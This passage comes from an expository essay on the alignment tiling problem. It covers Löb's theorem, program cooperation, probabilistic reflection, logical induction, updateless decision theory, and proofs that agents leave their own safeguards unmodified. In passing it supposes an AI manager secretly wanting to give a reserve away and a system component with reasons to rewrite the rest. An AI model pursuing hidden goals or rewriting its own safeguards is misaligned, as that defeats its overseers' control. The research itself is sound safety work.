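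The rules for knowledge have a more serious problem, which doesn't involve the repeating rule. They lead to a contradiction when applied to the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". In this logic, whatever an agent knows is true, so if the agent knew the sentence, it would be true and the agent would not know it. This proves that the agent doesn't know the sentence, which is exactly what the sentence states. But in this logic an agent also knows everything the logic proves, so the agent does know it. Philosophers call this the knower paradox. The paper intends to combine these rules for knowledge with unrestricted self-reference, and the paradox shows that they can't be combined. The argument doesn't affect the rules for belief, since a belief can be false.

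### When Löb's theorem helps

Löb's theorem can also lead programs to trust each other. The paper on Löb-safe logics describes work by Barasz and colleagues (2014) on programs that play the prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's source code. Suppose programs A and B each cooperate exactly when PA proves that the other cooperates. Both then cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If PA proves that both cooperate, each program finds the proof it is searching for, and both do cooperate. PA can prove this implication from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it proves that both cooperate. Each program finds that proof and cooperates.

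The two programs can cooperate even if their code is quite different, unlike programs that cooperate only with exact copies. If PA is sound, a defector cannot exploit either of them, because PA will not prove that the defector cooperates.

Löb's theorem helps here because a proof that the programs will cooperate makes them cooperate, so "if it is provable, it is true" follows from their code. X has no similar shortcut, because proving that a successor will accept chocolate doesn't make it accept chocolate. The lazy program with the button falls between these cases, since a proof that it was good made it good, but only in a sense that no longer required anyone to press the button.

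Barasz and colleagues' programs search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Andrew Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and used it to design programs that limit their searches and still cooperate with copies of themselves and with other suitable programs.

Payor found Löb's theorem unsatisfying as an account of how the players choose, and devised programs that cooperate without it. Program A cooperates when PA proves "if A provably cooperates, then B cooperates", and program B does the same with the names exchanged. If PA proves that A cooperates, then it also proves "if B provably cooperates, then A cooperates", because a conditional is true whenever its second half is. That is B's condition, so B cooperates. This shows that if A provably cooperates, then B cooperates, which is the statement PA must prove for A to cooperate.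 So A cooperates, and by the same argument so does B. Payor separately sketches a proof that such a program cooperates only when its partner provably cooperates, so nobody can exploit it if PA is sound.

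## Trust based on probability instead of proof

The programs in the last two sections act only on what they can prove. People seldom have proof that someone they rely on will act well, and settle for thinking it likely. A program could do the same if it assigned probabilities to statements, including mathematical ones, and chose the action with the highest expected value. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport recount in *Understanding Trust* (2025).

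### Why the theorem fails for probabilities

Suppose a program can prove facts about the probabilities it assigns. The counterpart of Löb's theorem would be:

*If the program proves "if I give φ a probability of at least 90%, then φ is true", then it proves φ.*

A falsehood such as 0 = 1 is a counterexample. The program proves that 0 does not equal 1, so it can prove that it gives "0 ≠ 1" a probability of nearly 100%. It can also prove that the probabilities of a statement and its denial add up to 100%, and therefore that it gives 0 = 1 much less than 90%. A conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the program proves "if I give 0 = 1 a probability of at least 90%, then 0 = 1" without proving that 0 = 1.

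This argument does not work in Peano arithmetic (PA). PA proves that 0 does not equal 1, but it cannot prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1, because that would prove its own consistency. A theory might prove both a sentence and its negation, whereas a program gives each sentence only one probability.

Löb's argument fails for probabilities at the repeating rule, which says that if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable. A program that gives φ a probability of at least 90% may be certain only that it gives φ at least 89.99%. The gap can be as small as one likes, but the argument works only if the gap is zero.

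Armstrong did not show that an agent of this kind would approve a successor. Anyone who wanted to show this first had to know whether a program can have accurate beliefs about its own probabilities.

### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

In 1936 the logician Alfred Tarski showed that a consistent formal theory cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is false". Assigning probabilities to sentences seems to lead to a similar problem. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If you give it less than 30%, it is true and you know it, so you should be certain of it. If you give it 30% or more, it is false, and you should reject it.

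Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way out through a week-long workshop. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem. Write P(φ) for the probability a program really gives φ. Their reflection principle has two parts:

- If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, the program is certain that it does.
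- If the program gives any chance at all to the claim that P(φ) lies between a and b, endpoints included, then it does.

A program that obeys the principle assigns the troublesome sentence a probability of exactly 30%. It assigns 100% probability to the claim that this probability is between 29.99% and 30.01%, but it cannot determine whether it is below 30%. It assigns a 30% chance to the probability being slightly below 30%, which would make the sentence true, and a 70% chance to it not being below. These assignments are consistent with each other. The program can determine its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. A contributor to the discussion of the result compared this to programming, where people avoid testing whether two decimal numbers are exactly equal.

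The four researchers used a fixed-point theorem to prove that such an assignment of probabilities exists, but the theorem gives no method for computing one. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, they therefore did not claim to have removed the Löbian obstacle. They said that doing so would still require a computable version and a worked example of an agent using it to modify itself.

A reader also found that the principle does not guarantee good decisions. Let G be the sentence "you assign this statement a probability less than 10%", so that the program assigns G a probability of exactly 10%. Option A pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while option B pays $5. A is worth $9 on average. But suppose the program assigns probability 1 to choosing B. The principle does not restrict the probabilities it assigns in a case it has ruled out, so it may calculate that G would probably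 be true if it chose A. It then values A at less than $5 and chooses B, as it predicted.

Later research at MIRI produced "reflective oracles", which let an agent form hypotheses about other agents like itself. *Seeking Collaborators* explains that they work by letting a computation look ahead to the result of any computation, including its own. No known computer could do this. An agent that trusted its successor on this basis would also be relying on foresight, which the Vingean principle rules out.

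*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers adding to a theory the principle that everything the theory proves has probability 1. This principle resembles the soundness schema, but the paper suggests that it might not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because a probability of 1 does not entail truth. Weaver's assertibility avoids the conflict in a similar way, by replacing "true" with a weaker word.

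### A market in mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, describes a reasoner that can be computed. A traditional argument for obeying the laws of probability is that otherwise a bookmaker could offer you a set of bets that you would accept and be certain to lose money on. The argument assumes that the bookmaker knows only what you know. This is hard to define in mathematics, because two people can accept the same axioms but differ in what they have had time to work out. A bookmaker with a faster computer could beat anyone who was still calculating. The title of a shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), refers to the fact that nobody is aware of everything that follows from what they know.

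Garrabrant and his colleagues ask only that the reasoner not be *easy* to beat. They treat its beliefs as prices in a market where programs, called traders, buy and sell contracts on mathematical sentences. Each contract pays $1 if its sentence is true, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices do not let any sufficiently fast trader make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money. The algorithm for building one combines more and more traders into a single "supertrader" and sets each day's prices so that the supertrader has nothing to gain by trading.

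Suppose nobody can quickly predict the later digits of π. If the market kept charging 20 cents for contracts saying that a given later digit is 7, a simple trader could keep selling them and make an average of about 10 cents on each. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents.

The same reasoning produces trust in one's future beliefs. If a contract cost 60 cents today and its expected price next month were 70 cents, a trader could profit by buying now and selling later. A logical inductor therefore learns to set today's price close to the average price it expects in future. It also comes to believe, roughly, that if it is confident of a statement a year from now, the statement is probably true. It can believe this without knowing which statements those will be, so this trust satisfies the Vingean principle. An agent that used only proofs could not reach the corresponding belief about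 its own theory.

These properties hold only in the limit. A logical inductor may make any particular kind of mistake a finite number of times, and an observer cannot tell from the guarantee whether it has stopped. Demski and colleagues note that its early beliefs can be almost anything. If the reserve's manager were a logical inductor, the council could be sure that the manager's trust in its own future beliefs would eventually be justified, but not that this would happen before the next flood.

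### Why trust in the limit is hard to use

Trusting a future self's beliefs is different from trusting it to make decisions. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited tiling result for agents that use logical induction. An agent tiles if its properties persist through successive versions because no version wants to change them. An agent that uses logical induction learns to expect that its own choices will do at least as well as those of any program that quickly prints a fixed list of actions. But the proof works by writing out the other program's actions in advance, so it does not cover a successor that reacts to its surroundings or is as complex as the agent.

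The proof also covers only a fixed number of future steps. Each step relies on an approximation that becomes accurate after enough time. If the agent needs to trust itself for ten steps, it can wait until all ten approximations are accurate. But if the number of steps grows by one each day, so does the number of approximations, and there may never be a day when all of them are accurate. The agent might then refuse to start a long plan that would be best if completed, because it doubts that it will complete it.

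A follow-up, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, tries to avoid this by having the agent look only one step ahead. It assumes that the agent trusts its future beliefs and that the environment is fair, meaning roughly that the environment does not penalise an action merely because this kind of agent chose it. It also makes two further assumptions about the agent.

One of these is that the agent values "I take an action" the same as the specific action it ends up taking. This can fail when somebody can predict the agent. Suppose an agent picks heads or tails and wins $1 if an opponent guesses wrong, but the opponent always guesses right. After each loss, the agent notices that the other choice would have won. It may come to value heads and tails at 50 cents each, but "I play something" at nothing. It would then be willing to pay for changes to itself that don't help.

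The agent can also work out what an alternative program would do next. For example, an agent that remembers only some of a dance's steps might want to turn itself into a program that knows them all. If it can compute that program's next step, it can copy the step without rewriting itself.

The proof requires each version of the agent to choose the action it thinks best, so the agent cannot explore by occasionally acting at random. Without this exploration, it learns little about the actions it never takes, and its beliefs about their consequences can become nonsensical, as in the $10 example. The proof also treats several equalities as exact, although logical inductors reach them only in the limit. It does not settle whether the small errors would build up over a long chain of successors.

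### How small risks add up

A small risk of error at each step adds up as the chain gets longer. With the independent 1% risk per change that worried Yudkowsky, the chance that 100 successions all go well is about 37%. The odds are much better if each version is more reliable than the one before. For example, if succession n has a failure chance of 0.01/n², the tenth has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing and the hundredth has a 1 in a million chance. The chance that every succession goes well is then about 98%, even if the chain never ends.

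| Chance of failure at succession n | 10 successions | 100 successions | 1,000 successions | Without end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 1%, divided by n | 97% | 95% | 93% | 0% |
| 1%, divided by n² | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

An endless chain has some chance of surviving only if no single failure is certain and the failure chances add up to a finite total. In the middle row, the risk at each step falls towards zero, but the total still grows without limit. It grows so slowly, though, that the chance of survival would stay above one half for more than 10²⁹ successions. A guarantee that errors eventually vanish, like the one for logical induction, is therefore little help in judging a chain's prospects unless it also includes how fast they vanish.

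Testing alone could hardly establish risks as small as those in the last row. Someone would need about 3 million trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the hundredth succession had a failure chance below 1 in a million.

These figures assume that failures are independent. If every version copied the same design, and the only danger was a 1% chance that the design was flawed, the chain would have a 99% chance of survival whatever its length.

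### An agent that should not need binding

The risk would also be smaller if no version of the agent had a reason to change the next one. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is an attempt to describe such an agent. A UDT agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it is in.

The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in the same year. Omega, a being that can predict you perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. You know all this, and the coin has landed heads.

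Paying now seems to be a pure loss, and the two most popular decision theories, causal and evidential decision theory, advise against it. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying was worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average, compared with nothing for refusing. Anyone who heard about the game in advance would want to sign a contract forcing them to pay after heads. A UDT agent pays without a contract because it keeps using the probabilities it had at the start, so it still counts the gain it would have made after tails.

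Such an agent should have no use for precommitment, at least when only its knowledge changes. UDT assumes that the agent's aims stay the same, so it does not help Ana, who by February cares less about her trip than she did in January. It fits Kydland and Prescott's government better, because that government's aims do not change. A UDT government that had announced it would not protect houses on a flood plain would refuse to build dams even after people had moved in. But this would discourage people from moving in only if they could tell that their government followed UDT. Omega can predict the agent perfectly, but homebuyers might mistake a UDT government for an ordinary one.

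Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time. Suppose an agent has to press a red or green button twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that it presses red the other time, it expects $4.50 from pressing red and only $1 from pressing green, so it presses red. The same happens whenever it thinks that chance is more than two thirds. Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, avoids this mistake by choosing a whole policy at once, which specifies what to do in every situation.

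### Three theorems about leaving oneself alone

*Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, gives the first published proof that UDT agents tile. The paper is about when an AI system would leave its own safeguards in place. Demski and colleagues present their proofs as sketches, and each concludes that the agent "does not strictly prefer" to modify itself. That is, no self-modification has a higher expected value than the best alternative. A self-modification may still have an equal expected value, so a designer who wanted the agent to stay as it is would also have to make it break ties against modifying itself.

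The first theorem shows that an agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself if the world is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on how the agent behaves and not on what led it to behave that way. For every policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it. For example, instead of rewiring itself on Monday in order to turn left on Friday, a robot could pretend to rewire itself on Monday and then decide to turn left on Friday. The two policies are equally good because they produce the same behaviour and the world is fair.

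Fairness rules out more situations than it seems to. A lender might charge less interest to a manager whose code contains a fixed rule for repaying debts than to one that would repay just as reliably by its own judgement, because the rule is easier to check. This would make the world unfair in this sense and give even a UDT manager a reason to bind itself.

Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying for another reason. UDT 1.1 makes all its decisions in a single calculation, so it has no later decision to trust. A realistic agent has to do new thinking when it meets a new situation, which is the case the Vingean principle covers.

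The second theorem therefore turns to UDT 1.0. It keeps the fairness assumption and adds that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent will judge each of that policy's actions, considered individually, to be at least as good as the action it actually takes. This rules out the button problem, where the green policy is better but pressing green looks worse. Suppose the agent strictly preferred to rewire itself. Acting like the rewired agent without rewiring would be an equally good policy, so the agent would have to judge this imitation at least as good as rewiring, which contradicts its strict preference. The proof is valid, but Demski and colleagues object that it derives trust from a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

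The third theorem makes the agent reason about how it will decide. It covers only modifications that fix one other choice and do not cause further modifications. Suppose the reserve's manager acts on Monday, when a storm is forecast, and again on Friday, when the river has risen. On Monday it could rewrite itself so that it will buy sandbags on Friday. Its reasoning goes like this:

1. The rewrite is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it and then buying sandbags on Friday. This is a more detailed fairness assumption. Say the value is 70.
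2. The best pair of choices that involves no rewriting on Monday must be worth at least 70. Perhaps ordering pumps on Monday and opening the floodgates on Friday is worth 80.
3. The manager expects at least 80 from its best Monday action if it will take "whichever Friday action belongs to the best pair", even if it does not know which action that is. Demski and colleagues call this *faith in joint argmax*.
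4. The manager is certain that this Friday action will also be the one that looks best when it considers Friday's choice separately. This assumption again rules out traps like the one with the buttons.
5. The manager knows that on Friday it will choose whatever looks best. It therefore already expects to take the right action on Friday, and its best ordinary action on Monday is worth at least 80.

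The rewrite is worth 70, so the manager does not rewrite itself. It only has to know the rule by which it will choose, without predicting that it will open the floodgates. This improves on the proof-based designs, in which a parent could not approve a successor equal to itself without the soundness schema.

### How much the third theorem assumes

Demski and colleagues call the restriction to changing a single choice severe. They expect it can be loosened, but think some limit will remain for agents that learn, because an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change. The formal model also treats every self-modification as certain to work.

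They are equally critical of step 3, which requires the manager to know the value of a choice without knowing the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. A chess player may well expect to find a good move, but the assumption requires her estimate to be as high as if she had already found the best one.

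Step 3 would also hold if the manager overestimated how good its future choices would be. The theorem is about what an agent prefers given its own beliefs, so an overconfident manager would leave itself unchanged as readily as a reliable one. So would a manager that wanted to give the reserve to a property developer. The theorem can help preserve a good agent, but somebody else has to establish that the agent is good.

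Finally, the agent has to hold accurate expectations about its own expectations. The reflection principle shows that this can be consistent, but gives no way to compute such expectations. Logical induction is computable, but it does not fit well with UDT, which relies on the agent's earliest beliefs. A logical inductor forms those beliefs before it has done much computation.

Demski and colleagues illustrate the alternative they want with a variant of counterfactual mugging. Omega now uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and shows you some practice tosses first. In one version, Omega pays you $100 after tails if you would have paid the $10 after seeing those same practice tosses. You should learn from the tosses and pay only if you think the chance of heads is below 10/11. In another version, your chance of getting the $100 after tails depends on how likely you were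 to pay across all the practice tosses you might have seen. You should ignore the tosses and always pay. UDT 1.1 gets both right because it uses new information exactly when doing so was the best plan from the start. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own calculations in the same way, so that it isn't stuck with its poor early beliefs.

No one has yet shown how to build one. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences at any time, and a sentence describing its whole state of belief would be too long to be among them. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for these longer sentences, which let each change of belief count as learning a new fact. But a reasoner can satisfy his rules while being certain that its beliefs will never change, so Demski and colleagues regard the proposal as incomplete.

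### Work since the theorems

Demski no longer pursues the proof-based approach. In the discussion under *Seeking Collaborators*, he wrote that results based on probability seem strong enough and that their solutions look less suspicious. He also thinks maximising expected value better describes how agents act. He would rather prove that a whole system has certain safety properties than require a proof for every action. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, though he hopes Payor's result can replace it there.

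The reader who had prompted these remarks suggested focusing on AI systems in which part of the learning method stays fixed, since they might be easier to reason about than systems that can rewrite everything. Demski asked in reply how anyone would become confident that part of a system they did not understand would stay fixed. The system might contain a component with its own reasons to rewrite the rest. This is a good reason to study self-modification even if nobody intends to allow it, but it does not show that theorems about idealised agents would apply to such a system.

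Few people are working on the problem. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski wrote that he knew of no one else from the earlier research who was still studying it. In early 2025 he recruited a small group, including his two co-authors, through a training programme. The group was still meeting weekly in January 2026, and he had funding for the rest of that year.

By then Demski had also written a second paper, *Communication & Trust*. It treats every action as having some chance of disrupting the agent's later reasoning, instead of assuming that a special class of modifications always works. Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) trace the paper to Garrabrant's suggestion that the theorems might improve if an agent's different instances could communicate. Demski's first informal proof was wrong, and he discarded several drafts. He hoped that in 2026 he could use Eisenstat's theory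 of concepts to define notions such as agency for agents whose way of describing the world changes.

An unrefereed manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, tries to weaken step 3 of the third theorem. It first allows the manager to underestimate what a pair of choices is worth. If the manager expects only 78 from a pair worth 80, it might prefer a rewrite worth 79, but the advantage it sees in rewriting can't exceed the 2 points it has underestimated. The manuscript then assumes that the manager repeatedly faces the same kind of decision, with constant average rewards, and learns from the results. It argues that the advantage the manager sees in rewriting itself, averaged over all its decisions so far, will shrink to zero.

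A manager's average error can shrink to zero even if it never stops making mistakes. Suppose the manager wrongly prefers a rewrite on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes only 20 such mistakes in a million days, and its average error keeps falling, but a single rewrite that it can't undo may be enough to ruin it. In an emergency such as the cracked dam, the manager also has no run of similar cases to learn from.

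The manuscript's conclusion depends on further assumptions. One is that what the agent does in one situation carries no information about what it does in another. A weaker condition that the agent can check for itself can replace this assumption, but the agent may then settle for less than the best policy. Alternatively, the agent can commit to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. It does not have to try an irreversible rewrite, because it can learn the same thing by pretending. But some ordinary actions are irreversible too, such as spending the whole reserve in a dry year, and a council would not want its manager to try them.

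Even if the proofs are correct, they cover only modifications that change a single choice, and they assume that the predecessor and successor share one set of beliefs, as a program does with a later version of itself. The manuscript leaves open what happens when the successor runs the same method but forms its beliefs separately, as a newly built program would.
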